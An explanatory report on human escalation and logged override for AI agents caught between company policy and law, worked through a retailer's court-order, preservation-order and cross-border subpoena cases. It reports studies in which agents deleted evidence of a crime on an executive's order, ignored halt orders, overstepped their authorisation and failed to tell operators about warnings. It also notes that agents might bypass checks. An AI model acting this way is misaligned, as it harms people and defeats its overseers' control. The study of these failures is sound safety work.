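# Human escalation and logged override when an AI agent is blocked by a conflict between policy and law

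## When an agent's instructions and the law disagree

Human escalation with logged override is a procedure for an AI agent that reaches a step it should neither take nor refuse on its own judgement. The agent delays the action, a person with authority decides whether to allow it, and the system records the decision and the reasons. The procedure matters most when the organisation's rules conflict with the law and the software doesn't specify which to follow.

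An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools without a human approving each one. Its deployer is the organisation that runs it and answers for its use. Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, observe in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal rules on authority, negligence and record-keeping assume human conduct, where an organisation can explain an event because somebody approved it or acted on it. When an agent takes the decisive step alone, it becomes hard to say who exercised judgement, and escalation puts a person back at that step.

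### How an agent acts and where the check sits

The language model inside an agent cannot touch a database or send an email. It produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a request: the name of a tool and a set of arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the cycle. The model emits the request, the deployer's code runs the operation, the result goes back to the model, and the model either asks for another operation or stops. To delete a customer's record the model might emit the name of a deletion tool and a customer number, and the record stays where it is until other software acts on the request. (A few tools, web search among them, run on Anthropic's own servers, and there the deployer usually sees the request only once the operation is over.)

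A policy engine occupies the gap between request and execution. It is software outside the model that checks each proposed action against written rules before the action runs. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a formal account. They treat each rule as a function $\pi(A, P, s^*, \Sigma)$, where $A$ is the agent's identity, $P$ the steps it has taken so far on the task, $s^*$ the action it proposes and $\Sigma$ the facts the engine holds about all the deployer's agents. The value lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the probability that the action would break the rule. With several rules in force, the engine computes the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

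$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Two rules that return 0.2 and 0.5 combine to give $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Most practical rules return only 0 or 1. The steps so far matter because a database read and an email may each be harmless, but a read followed by an email to an outsider may be a leak. Kaptein and colleagues also require that the same inputs always produce the same answer, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

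Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a commercial policy engine available to all customers on 3 March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The engine sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools and blocks everything that no rule permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an online retailer with one rule that permits refunds under $500 and another that forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The engine blocks a $200 refund on a four-month-old order because a forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one, whichever it reads first.

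That engine returns only yes or no, but other designs add a third result. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that runs tool-using agents and maps every proposed call to allow, prompt or deny. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has allow, ask and deny rules and checks the deny rules first. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the third result is "review", for an action that is lawful but consequential. Escalation is a more demanding version of this third result. It puts a blocked action on hold until a human decides, and that human must be entitled to make the decision, which a user clicking through a confirmation prompt may not be. Escalation also has to stay fairly rare. AWS warns that deployers who rely on human approval as their main control give up the agent's autonomy and risk tiring out the approvers.

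An instruction in a prompt makes some actions less likely but rules none out. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, which is fine as guidance but unsuitable where a rule must hold. Models also fail to separate commands from data reliably, so an attacker can plant instructions in a customer's message or a tool's output. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into automatic gates, starts from cases where the agent finishes the task but breaks the policy on the way, and the tool runs the offending call without flagging it. Checks inside the agent's own code are more robust than prompts, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them. It could also try to bypass an external engine, a problem they leave open.

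Experimental support comes partly from robotics. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, placed a separate governance layer between simulated robots' plans and their actions. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions over 1,000 randomised trials. Rival methods that filtered actions before execution did equally well, so the result supports checking actions beforehand more than it supports this particular design.

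An external enforcement layer still applies a rule exactly as written. *NOMOS* notes that a layer with no judgement of its own will also execute any defects in the rules. If a deployer's rule conflicts with the law, the layer will enforce the rule consistently and within microseconds.

### Policy and law

A rule is policy if the deployer can change it, as with a $500 limit on refunds. It is law if only a legislature, a regulator or a court can change it. A court order counts as law here even when it concerns one company and one lawsuit, because the company cannot lift it.

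The test applies to the duty, not to the file that contains it. A retailer with European customers may add a rule to its policy engine against exporting their data. It can delete that rule at any time, but the legal duty will remain. The rule set may not show which rules the law requires, so staff can mistake a legal duty for company policy. They can also mistake for law a precaution that the company's own lawyers invented and could drop.

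In principle, law outranks policy. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that advanced agents should have a general obligation to obey the law and should reject illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. Rejecting illegal actions is not enough when the law requires the agent to act, because refusing would then break the law. The rule also does not settle cases where the agent cannot tell whether the law applies or where two laws conflict, and lawyers' rules for ranking norms do not always resolve such conflicts.

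### Three cases at one retailer

A retailer sells in the United States and Europe, and its agent looks up, corrects, exports and deletes customer records.

In case A, the retailer's policy forbids disclosing customer records to outsiders, but a valid court order requires it to disclose certain records. The agent proposes an export and the policy engine blocks it. The legal position is clear, and the only obstacle is a rule that the retailer wrote and can change.

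In case B, the retention policy requires the retailer to delete 340 old records. A preservation order, which is a court's instruction to keep material that may serve as evidence in a lawsuit, appears to cover them, but this is uncertain. If the order covers the records, the retailer must keep them. Otherwise, it should delete them as the policy requires.

OpenAI faced this conflict in a copyright suit by news publishers. A magistrate judge's order of 13 May, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), directed the company to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or privacy laws might require it. OpenAI explains in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it normally removed deleted chats within 30 days unless the law required it to keep them, so its written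 policy already gave way to law. By OpenAI's account, the court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded the company's Enterprise product, and the duty to keep new data ended on 26 September. The law firm Duane Morris adds in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI still had to retain the data it had already segregated. The right treatment of a deleted chat therefore depended on the product and the date, and an agent that had read the order only once, in May, would have been wrong by October.

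In case C, a United States subpoena, a compulsory demand for documents, seeks records of European customers that the retailer's European subsidiary holds. European data protection law restricts their transfer, and the retailer can change neither the subpoena nor that law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains the European requirements in *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a transfer needs both a legal basis for the processing under Article 6 and a separate ground for the transfer under Chapter V. A foreign authority's request does not by itself provide either, and both are required even where refusal would bring sanctions abroad.

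Which company receives the subpoena also matters. If a United States authority sends its demand directly to the European subsidiary, Article 48 applies, and the demand is enforceable in Europe only on the basis of an international agreement. If the demand goes to an American parent company, which then asks its subsidiary for the data, Article 48 does not apply, but sending the data to the parent is still a transfer and needs both a legal basis and a ground for transfer. Disclosure is not automatically illegal in either case, since other legal bases and grounds for transfer may exist. Where a treaty provides only for cooperation between authorities, the EDPB says that a company should generally refer the requesting authority to the competent national one, so the lawful answer in case C may be a referral rather than sending the data or refusing.

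### What happens without a route to a person

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an unfinished, single-author draft for an internet standard, lists three ways an agent fails when it meets such a step and has no protocol to follow. It exceeds its authority, stalls without telling anyone, or keeps running after its task has ended. In each case, the humans in charge find out too late. The retailer faces the first two risks. Because the engine is cautious, the retailer also risks having an agent that always refuses.

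There is some direct evidence of what agents do when they have to guess. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models as agents managing staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The agents saw messages implying that the executive had injured an employee who had found fraud, and the executive then asked them to delete that employee's messages. Across ten runs per model, the agents deleted the evidence in 105 of 160 runs, and in 85 of those they reasoned openly about the fraud or the violence first. GPT 4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large complied every time. Four models never complied, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to summon help in all ten runs. This was a single simulated scenario, the prompt strongly favoured obedience, the models date from January 2026 or earlier, and some may have recognised that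 they were being tested. Still, the models split sharply over a flagrant crime, so the outcome of a less clear-cut case like the retailer's could depend on which model the company bought.

In case A, nobody has read the order, so an agent that guesses in favour of it may send records to a forger or send more than the court asked for. If the agent guesses in favour of policy, the retailer disobeys a court. Always refusing leads to the same disobedience, even though everyone has followed the rules when the engine returns "deny" and the agent reports the task as not permitted. Stalling silently is worse in one respect, because the legal team may believe that the export is under way while the deadline passes.

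In Case B, some errors are worse than others. Deleting the records may permanently destroy evidence. If the agent silently stalls, the records are kept for now, but no one learns that a question exists, and another clean-up job may delete them next week. An agent that refuses every deletion that might relate to a lawsuit will eventually stop the retention policy from working and leave the retailer holding personal data that it promised or was obliged to erase. The order may also cover only some of the 340 records, in which case an agent that treats the batch as a single yes-or-no choice will be wrong either way.

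If the agent guesses wrong in case C, it sends data across a border without a legal basis, and the retailer cannot get the data back. If it refuses outright, the company may breach the subpoena even though a lawful channel was available. If it stalls without telling anyone, nobody looks for that channel before the deadline passes.

### Three questions

A designated operator has to decide each escalated case, meaning a named natural person whom the deployer has authorised to do so. Artzt and deVadoss call oversight meaningful only when the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before harm occurs, so naming an operator is not enough.

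An override is a human decision that lets a blocked action go ahead, in whole or in part. What must happen before the agent proceeds depends on the case. Case A requires a policy waiver, an override that sets aside the retailer's own rule once, after someone has confirmed that the order is genuine and what it covers. Case B first requires a legal determination, a reasoned finding by a person competent to make it on whether the preservation order covers these records. This finding interprets the law rather than waiving it. Case C also requires a legal determination, on both sides of the Atlantic, and a manager's approval cannot replace it.

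The system stores an override record of what the engine or the agent blocked, who let it proceed, on what grounds and within what limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would have the system record every decision, whether or not the action goes ahead. This matters in case B, where a decision to keep the records may need as much explaining as a decision to delete them. If the other side in the lawsuit later asks why some of the 340 no longer exist, the retailer will have to answer from the override record.

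## How a system detects a conflict and finds it cannot resolve it

Some part of the system has to detect the conflict over the 340 records in case B before anyone can decide what to do with them. A policy engine does not do this by default, because its rules do not include a preservation order in the legal department's inbox. Even if someone loads the order, the engine may return an ordinary "deny" that looks like every other refusal in the log. To detect the conflict, the system has to establish what the action is, which rules apply to it, what each rule requires, and whether the retailer can comply with all of them at once.

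### From a tool call to a result

The agent in case B outputs the name of a deletion tool and 340 customer numbers. But the retention policy refers to records past a certain age, and the preservation order to material relevant to a lawsuit, so the system first has to look up each record's age, country and contents. It may also need to know the earlier steps, including those of other agents. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial firm's advisory agent that reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. A check has to cover both agents' steps to detect the breach.

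Next, the system has to find the applicable rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching machine-readable legal instruments to every agent. Each instrument's legal context clause lists the jurisdictions and kinds of activity in which the agent works and points to the relevant law. For each action, the system selects the provisions that apply based on the other party's jurisdiction, the class of data and the class of activity. It then records which version of each provision it used, since a later amendment can change the legal position retrospectively.

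Keeping that list current takes work. Australia's federal register lets software fetch an Act as it stood on a given date, but most registers send no machine-readable notice when the law changes. A preservation order in a private lawsuit will not appear in a register of legislation. Somebody at the retailer has to enter it, describe its scope in fields the engine can match, and correct the entry when the court clarifies the order. In OpenAI's case, the court did so after two weeks.

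The third step is to evaluate each rule. Code can settle whether a record is past its retention date. In the design by Blycha and colleagues, a provision that nobody has coded goes either to a "semantic evaluator", which compares the action with the provision's text, or to a person. They note that most existing work on turning law into code consists of pilots for prescriptive rules, such as tax calculation and eligibility for benefits. A test such as "relevant to the claims in this lawsuit" is different, and the correct result is often "unknown". An engine that can store only "applies" and "does not apply" has to convert "unknown" into one of them, which leaves no record that the question was unresolved.

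Last, the system combines the results, and it needs to score refusing the action as well as taking it. The violation probability that Kaptein and colleagues compute covers only the proposed action, so it doesn't reflect a duty to act. In case A, the export scores 1 because company policy forbids it. If the court order is genuine, refusing the export would also score 1, and only this second score distinguishes case A from an employee's improper request for the same file. The retailer has a conflict if both scores are high, and may have a conflict if one is high and the other is unknown, which is usually how the problem will first appear.

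### What counts as a conflict

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use this definition:

$$\text{Conflict}(\phi, \psi) \leftrightarrow O\phi \wedge O\psi \wedge \neg\Diamond(\phi \wedge \psi)$$

Here $O$ means "it is obligatory that" and $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that". Two obligations conflict when nobody can fulfil both. For a single record in case B, $\phi$ is deleting it and $\psi$ is keeping it. In the master's dissertation *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, Joyce (2020) defines a conflict as a case where the rules both require and forbid the same action. This definition suits a policy engine better, and it is equivalent to the first because forbidding deletion amounts to requiring that the record be kept.

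A permission and a prohibition do not conflict in this sense, because the retailer can satisfy both by doing nothing. So a rule that permits small refunds can coexist with a rule that forbids refunds on old orders. Conflicting obligations are more troublesome, because in standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory. This result is called normative explosion. Software that reasons from rules therefore has to isolate a conflict before it draws further conclusions.

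Some apparent conflicts turn out not to be conflicts. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) points out that an obligation to do something general does not oblige anyone to do it in a particular way. Someone who must cook need not do so by helping another person cook. Likewise, in case C the subpoena requires an answer, while European law restricts one way of answering, which is to transfer the records directly. If referring the American authority to its European counterpart is an adequate answer, there is no conflict. A system that tests only the transfer the agent proposed will report a deadlock without considering the referral.

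### Rules for ranking rules

Designers of software agents have borrowed three traditional legal rules for choosing between conflicting norms. A higher authority prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*), a specific norm over a general one (*lex specialis*), and a later norm over an earlier one (*lex posterior*). Joyce shows why more than one rule is needed with an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which one norm forbids eating with your fingers and another requires it if you are served asparagus. The example doesn't specify who made either norm or when, so only specificity can settle the conflict.

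Policy engines mostly use a cruder method, "deny wins", as when AWS's engine blocks an otherwise permitted refund because the order is too old. The four methods give these results for the retailer:

| Method | Case A: court order against disclosure policy | Case B: preservation order against retention policy | Case C: US subpoena against EU data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher over lower | The order, if it is genuine | The order, for whichever records it covers | No answer: neither legal system outranks the other |
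| Specific over general | The order, if it names particular records | Probably the order, for whichever records it covers | No clear answer: each is more specific in some respect |
| Later over earlier | The newer one, so reissuing the policy would defeat the order | The newer one, with the same flaw | No answer: a new demand from one state does not repeal another's law |
| Deny wins | Blocks the export and disobeys the court | Blocks deletion if the order is loaded and matches the record, and otherwise lets it run | Blocks the transfer and may breach the subpoena |

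When policy and law conflict, the system has to compare their authority first. Otherwise the retailer could avoid a court order by rewriting its handbook the following week. But comparing authority only determines which norm prevails once both apply. It cannot establish that the order in case A is genuine or which records the order in case B covers.

"Deny wins" always produces an answer, and it is sensible for ordinary access control, because a wrongly blocked refund does less damage than a leak. But it treats refusal as safe, which is false in case A. In case B, the hard part is describing the order accurately enough for the engine to match it, and the method protects evidence only if someone has already done so.

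### Case B in a formal calculus

Programmers have long been able to code rules that have exceptions. Blycha and colleagues cite Sergot and Kowalski, who in 1986 expressed the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. Olson and colleagues offer a more recent method, a defeasible calculus, in which a conclusion holds until a contrary statement defeats it. They designed it to track what a person wants over time, as when your sister tells you not to help her cook and weeks later asks you to chop the vegetables.

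Each statement in the calculus has a behaviour, a context and a time. Let $d$ be deleting a record, $e$ the fact that the record has passed its retention date, and $c$ the fact that the preservation order covers it. The retailer adopted its retention policy at time $t_1$ and the court made its order at the later time $t_2$:

$$\text{Obl}(d, e, t_1) \qquad\qquad \text{Imp}(d, c, t_2)$$

The first formula is "if the record has expired, deletion is obligatory" and the second is "if the order covers the record, deletion is impermissible". A statement about a broad context also applies to every narrower context within it, unless a later statement that applies there contradicts it.

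If a record has expired and the order plainly covers it, its context is $e \wedge c$ and both statements apply. The order came later, so it defeats the obligation to delete. This leaves $\text{Imp}(d, e \wedge c, t_n)$ at the present time $t_n$, so the retailer must keep the record. Olson and colleagues prove that the later statement prevails in every direct conflict, meaning one where both norms concern the same behaviour and their contexts overlap. If the order plainly does not cover an expired record, only the policy applies, and the retailer must delete the record.

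If nobody has established whether an expired record is covered, the system has $e$ as a fact but cannot derive $c$, so the prohibition does not apply. Nothing defeats the policy, and the calculus concludes that the retailer must delete the record instead of returning "unknown". Default reasoning assumes that no exception applies until someone shows that one does, which is reasonable for everyday decisions but not when the action may destroy evidence.

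The calculus also goes wrong if the retailer reissues its retention policy after the order arrives, because the policy is then the later statement and defeats the order. The formulas include a time but no authority. A designer would have to add a rank for authority, so that a contrary statement defeats a norm only if it has higher rank, or equal rank and a later date. The designer would also need a rule that returns "unresolved" when a higher-ranking prohibition depends on $c$ and the system can establish neither $c$ nor its negation. With both additions, the batch of 340 splits into records to delete, records to keep and records to escalate.

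An argumentation method shows that the ranking cannot resolve Case C. In the version Joyce uses, each norm is an argument, and two conflicting norms attack each other. A set of norms is admissible if its members do not attack one another and the set counterattacks anything that attacks a member. The subpoena and European data law each form an admissible set alone, but neither set can be enlarged because adding the other norm would create a conflict within it. The method therefore returns two equally good answers. Joyce's basic method assumes that the agent must then drop one of the norms, whereas escalation lets it keep both and wait.

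Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a ranking fails when norms are equal or incomparable, and suggest breaking the tie with numerical weights. Their simulated cleaning robot gives keeping rooms clean a weight of 1 and preventing injury to people a weight of 40,000. Weights would also produce an answer in case C, but it would depend on numbers chosen by a developer, which no court on either side of the Atlantic would have reason to respect.

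### Who raises the alarm

An escalation can start with the model, when the agent reports that it is unsure, or with the software outside it. Sato's draft of the Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) provides for both. Three of its ten trigger classes matter most here:

- Class 1, policy routing, applies when a written policy sends an action to a person instead of permitting or denying it. The policy has to come with a machine-readable rationale.
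- Class 2, agent uncertainty, applies when the agent marks human judgement as required. The action then goes on hold even if the policy engine would have permitted it.
- Class 5, jurisdictional conflict, applies when the outside layer determines that it cannot resolve a clash between the laws of two or more jurisdictions.

Case C fits Class 5, although the definition of that class includes no method for determining that a clash is unresolvable. Cases A and B do not fit, because they are conflicts between a company's policy and the law. They would have to enter through Class 1, if somebody had anticipated them and written a routing rule, or through Class 2, if the agent detected the problem. The draft also lets implementers define further classes, and a deployer that expects conflicts like these would benefit from adding a class for them.

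Blycha and colleagues put the decision entirely outside the model. Their "legal interlock" checks each action against the agent's legal instruments and returns one of four verdicts. The verdict is *allow* or *deny* when the clauses settle the matter, and *escalate* when they cannot or when a clause calls for a person. *Forward* passes the action to a central service that holds the agent's legal instruments, or to one that a contract with another company designates. A machine-learning component may add restrictions, such as by turning an *allow* into an *escalate*, but it can never turn a *deny* into an *allow*.

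Under this design the agent can neither suppress an escalation nor start one. That prevents a malfunctioning or manipulated agent from flooding the people who decide with escalations, but it also discards information. Suppose only the model has read an email in which a customer mentions that her lawyer has written to the retailer about a claim. No register records this yet, and the model may be the only component that can connect the email with the planned deletion. Sato's Class 2 would let the agent act on that connection.

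The interlock is a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question. In the nearest test they cite, Kereopa-Yorke and Praino placed a rule-based layer around four advisory chatbots for Australian state governments. The layer improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses, but Kereopa-Yorke and Praino limit their recommendations to single-turn advice and exclude agents.

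In Sato's draft, the system logs a discrepancy when the outside layer triggers an escalation but the agent has signalled no uncertainty. A deployer could use these entries to learn how often its model misses conflicts that the rules catch, but they would not reveal conflicts that both miss.

### Whether agents hold back by themselves

The outside layer would matter less if agents reliably noticed limits and stopped at them. Two 2026 studies tested whether they do, one with explicit signals to stop and the other with limits the agent had to respect unprompted.

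Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents valid credentials for a server and the harmless job of reporting how full its disk was. On connecting, each agent received a notice that prohibited automated access and asked AI agents to disconnect and tell their operator. Four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini withdrew every time, GPT-4o in 15 of 20 trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11 of 20. A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, mostly produced garbled output and never reached the notice. Without the notice, the five models finished the job in 98 of 100 trials, so the notice caused the withdrawals. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o went ahead in four trials out of five when its prompt claimed that the owner had authorised the check.

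Stopping an agent in the middle of a task proved harder. Munirathinam had agents run a series of server checks and inserted an order to halt after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 trials. They acknowledged the order in all 20 trials where it appeared in the conversation, but still completed the remaining checks. They never mentioned it when it appeared in a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested with the order in the command output, stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

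A further experiment with six models compared asking agents to halt with forcing them to. When only asked, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials, 20 of them with Gemini. Software that ended the agent's run as soon as the halt order appeared stopped all 120. Munirathinam says this result was guaranteed, because the software controls the loop in which the agent runs. The samples are small, the tasks harmless and most of the models old, so the percentages will not carry over to current systems. The variation between models is a more durable finding, and it means that a deployer that changes models may also change how its agent responds to a denial.

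A minor result was that, in 100 trials, agents that were warned but allowed to proceed never passed the warning on to their operators. A deployer should therefore have the outside layer notify the human rather than rely on the agent to do so.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 simulated office and technical tasks, each with a legitimate way to finish and a tempting shortcut beyond the agent's authority. One task is to draft a follow-up email from a contact record the agent already has. An agent that oversteps also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. No attacker is involved. Of the 13 models tested, those that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% and overstepped in 57%. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3%, but it completed just 27%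 of the tasks, so it may have overstepped less because it did less.

In 86% of the tasks Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so most tasks did not force the agent to break a limit. Repeating a task helped little. The three models that overstepped most did so in roughly 83% to 86% of attempts at any task where they had overstepped once. Separating planning from execution cut one model's overstepping rate from 61% to 8%, but the share of its compliant runs that succeeded fell from 94% to 23%.

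Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and warn against reading the rates as estimates for ordinary use. The rates also call for caution because some limits rest on implicit professional norms that people may disagree about, and a human auditor who examined 20 of the tasks found the compliant route feasible in only 70% of them. Even so, the study shows a gap in Class 2 triggers. An agent that gathers extra data because the data look useful will probably not report uncertainty, because it has not marked the step as doubtful in its reasoning.

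### How many alarms are real

Suppose the retailer's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them involve a real conflict between policy and law. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of real conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions, which are fairly generous assumptions. The detector will catch 9 real conflicts and miss 1. It will also flag about 100 of the other 9,990 actions. The retailer's staff will receive about 109 escalations a day, of which 9 are real conflicts.

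In general, if $p$ is the share of actions that involve a conflict, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of escalations that are real is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.001$, $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, this is 8.3%. Because $p is so small, the result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The table shows how the result changes if the retailer changes the detector or combines two, such as the model's own signal and the outside layer. For the combinations, both detectors are assumed to have the original rates and independent errors.

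| Detector | Escalations a day | Real conflicts caught | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| Two detectors, escalate if either fires | 209 | 9.9 | 5% |
| Two detectors, escalate only if both fire | 9 | 8.1 | 89% |

Perfect detection barely changes the share, while a tenfold cut in false alarms raises it to almost half. Requiring both detectors to fire looks best in the table, but it would let through nearly two real conflicts a day, and the assumption that the detectors fail independently is doubtful. If nobody has entered the preservation order anywhere, the model and the outside layer are likely to both miss it. Escalating when either detector fires is safer for irreversible actions such as deletion, but it nearly doubles the number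 of cases. People who see mostly false alarms also tend to check less carefully.

The retailer has easier ways to reduce the load than building a better detector. It can group actions that raise the same question, so that 340 deletion calls under one preservation order produce one escalation. It can also restrict conflict checks to tools that delete, disclose or transfer records. If those tools account for 500 of the 10,000 daily actions and all 10 real conflicts, the original detector would raise about 14 escalations a day, 9 of them real. However, the system would then miss any conflict over another kind of action.

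## What a human may authorise and what no approval can make lawful

When an escalation reaches someone at the retailer, that person can suspend only the retailer's own rules, such as its disclosure policy. An employee who approves an action that breaches the preservation order or the GDPR has decided to break the law, because the retailer has no power to suspend either one.

### Waiving a policy and interpreting an order

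In case A, a policy waiver is enough once the operator has confirmed the order, but the waiver should cover only the records named in the order. If the order names 40 customers and the agent proposed to export the whole customer file, the operator waives the policy for those 40 customers and leaves the rest of the export blocked.

Some internal policies are also promises to someone else. The retailer may have repeated its disclosure rule in its privacy notice or in a contract with a business customer. It can change its handbook on its own, but it cannot release itself from a contract, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission treats a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice. A valid court order will usually override such a promise, but a business partner's request for the same file will not. The operator therefore needs to know whom the rule protects as well as who wrote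 it.

In case B the operator cannot waive the order and can only determine which records it covers. Suppose the order covers customers who bought a certain product between 2021 and 2023, and 12 of the 340 bought nothing in those years. The operator finds that these 12 records fall outside the order, so the agent may delete them under the usual retention policy. The agent must keep the other 328, and no executive can authorise deleting any of them to save on storage costs or avoid embarrassment.

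Someone who grants waivers may refuse one for any business reason, and may grant one today and refuse the next. Two competent people making a legal determination from the same order and records should reach the same answer, and a court can later rule that both were wrong. If the operator's answer would change with the retailer's convenience, it is a waiver, even if the operator calls it a legal determination.

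Determinations are also uncertain, and how to check them depends on whether the doubts share a cause. Suppose a lawyer is 95% confident that each of the 12 records falls outside the order. If each doubt concerns a different customer's purchase history, the doubts are roughly independent, and the chance that all 12 fall outside the order is only $0.95^{12} \approx 54\%$, so someone should check the records individually. If all the doubts come from one question, such as whether a returned product counts as bought, the chance stays at 95%, but a mistake would lead the retailer to destroy all 12 records wrongly. The retailer can put that question to the court or to the other side's lawyers. Waiting does little harm in either case, because the retailer can still delete the records next month.

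If some of the customers are European, the GDPR may also apply to the 328. It accepts a legal obligation as a basis for processing only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. An American preservation order does not qualify, so the retailer would need another basis, such as its legitimate interest in defending the lawsuit. If it cannot find one, part of case B becomes a conflict between legal systems.

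### When two legal systems disagree

No internal decision can remove the conflict in case C. The retailer can narrow the request, ask a court or authority for relief, or decline one of the demands and accept the consequences.

Narrowing the demand is usually the easiest option. The retailer's lawyers can ask the party behind the subpoena to leave out the European customers, or to accept sales totals or records with codes in place of names. A narrower demand is also easier to meet under European law. Even where Article 48 makes the demand unenforceable in Europe, Article 49 permits transfers that are necessary for legal claims. European regulators interpret this exception strictly and expect such transfers to be occasional, to include only the data the claim needs, and to use anonymous or coded data where that is enough. Handing over 5,000 full customer files might fail this test, while 60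 coded order histories would pass and remove the conflict.

If negotiation fails, the retailer can ask the American court to cancel or limit the subpoena on grounds of comity, the respect that one country's courts show for another country's laws. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Aérospatiale* decision of 1987, which arose from a plane crash in Iowa. The French manufacturers argued that French law made it a crime to hand over the documents. The Court held that such a law does not take away an American court's power to order production, and pointed to five factors for judges to weigh:

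| Factor | What the retailer would try to show |
|---|---|
| Importance of the documents to the case | The customer records bear only on a side issue |
| How specific the request is | The subpoena demands every record and names no accounts |
| Whether the information originated in the United States | European customers gave it to the European subsidiary |
| Other ways to obtain it | American sales data or a treaty channel would serve |
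| The national interests at stake | Disclosure would harm European data protection more than refusal would harm the American case |

Many lower courts also consider hardship and good faith. The retailer could easily lose, as in *Finjan v. Zscaler* (2019), where a federal court in California ordered a company to produce a British employee's emails despite its objections under the GDPR. But a sincere attempt to comply counts when a court chooses a penalty. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of a Swiss company's lawsuit because Swiss law had prevented full disclosure and the company had acted in good faith.

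The retailer's last option is to refuse the subpoena and risk contempt of court. If it transfers the records without a valid ground, it risks a European fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Directors sometimes have to choose between such risks, but their choice doesn't make either breach lawful. Their choice is also a poor reason to release the agent's hold, because the retailer would be instructing software to break a law it knows applies.

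### The case for agents that refuse illegal orders

O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, argue that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal acts even when the people they work for order them. Their argument, published in 2025, has roughly seven premises:

1. Agents will be able to commit acts that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a person did them. The authors have in mind future agents that match human experts at any task on a computer.
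2. Agents will be able to follow law written in ordinary language. Current models already reason about legal texts with some reliability, so nobody has to translate every statute into code.
3. The law can impose duties on an agent without granting it rights. The authors call such an entity a "legal actor".
4. Nobody can delegate a power to break the law. Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, the duty to obey extends only to lawful instructions.
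5. Punishment after the fact deters software less than people. The authors imagine an AI prison warden that forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The state is immune from suit, the warden is not a legal person and the medical staff were deceived, so the prisoner has nobody to sue.
6. Agents will not obey the law by default. Developers cannot reliably make agents follow their owners' intentions, and an agent that did so perfectly would help a dishonest owner break the law.
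7. Laws passed by a democratic process are a more legitimate limit on agents than values chosen by AI companies.

The fourth premise matters most for the retailer, and it holds even for today's limited agents. The retailer has no power to delete a record that the preservation order covers, so its operator cannot give the agent that power.

The fifth premise is weaker here, because anyone the retailer harms can sue it. More than forty scholars met at a workshop, summarised in Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), and disagreed about this. Some thought rules adapted from employers' liability would give private companies adequate incentives. Others doubted it, because insurers would bear much of the cost and insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity. Few disputed that liability will deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human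 staff.

O'Keefe and colleagues also claim less than their title suggests. They think the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest for government, and they are unsure when the requirement is justified elsewhere. They care more about criminal, constitutional and basic tort law than about niche rules, and would consider letting an agent take some legal risk. It is therefore unclear whether their proposal would require the retailer's agent to respect a restriction on data transfers. The narrower claim that an approval cannot give the retailer a power it lacks does not depend on their proposal.

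### False alarms and contested law

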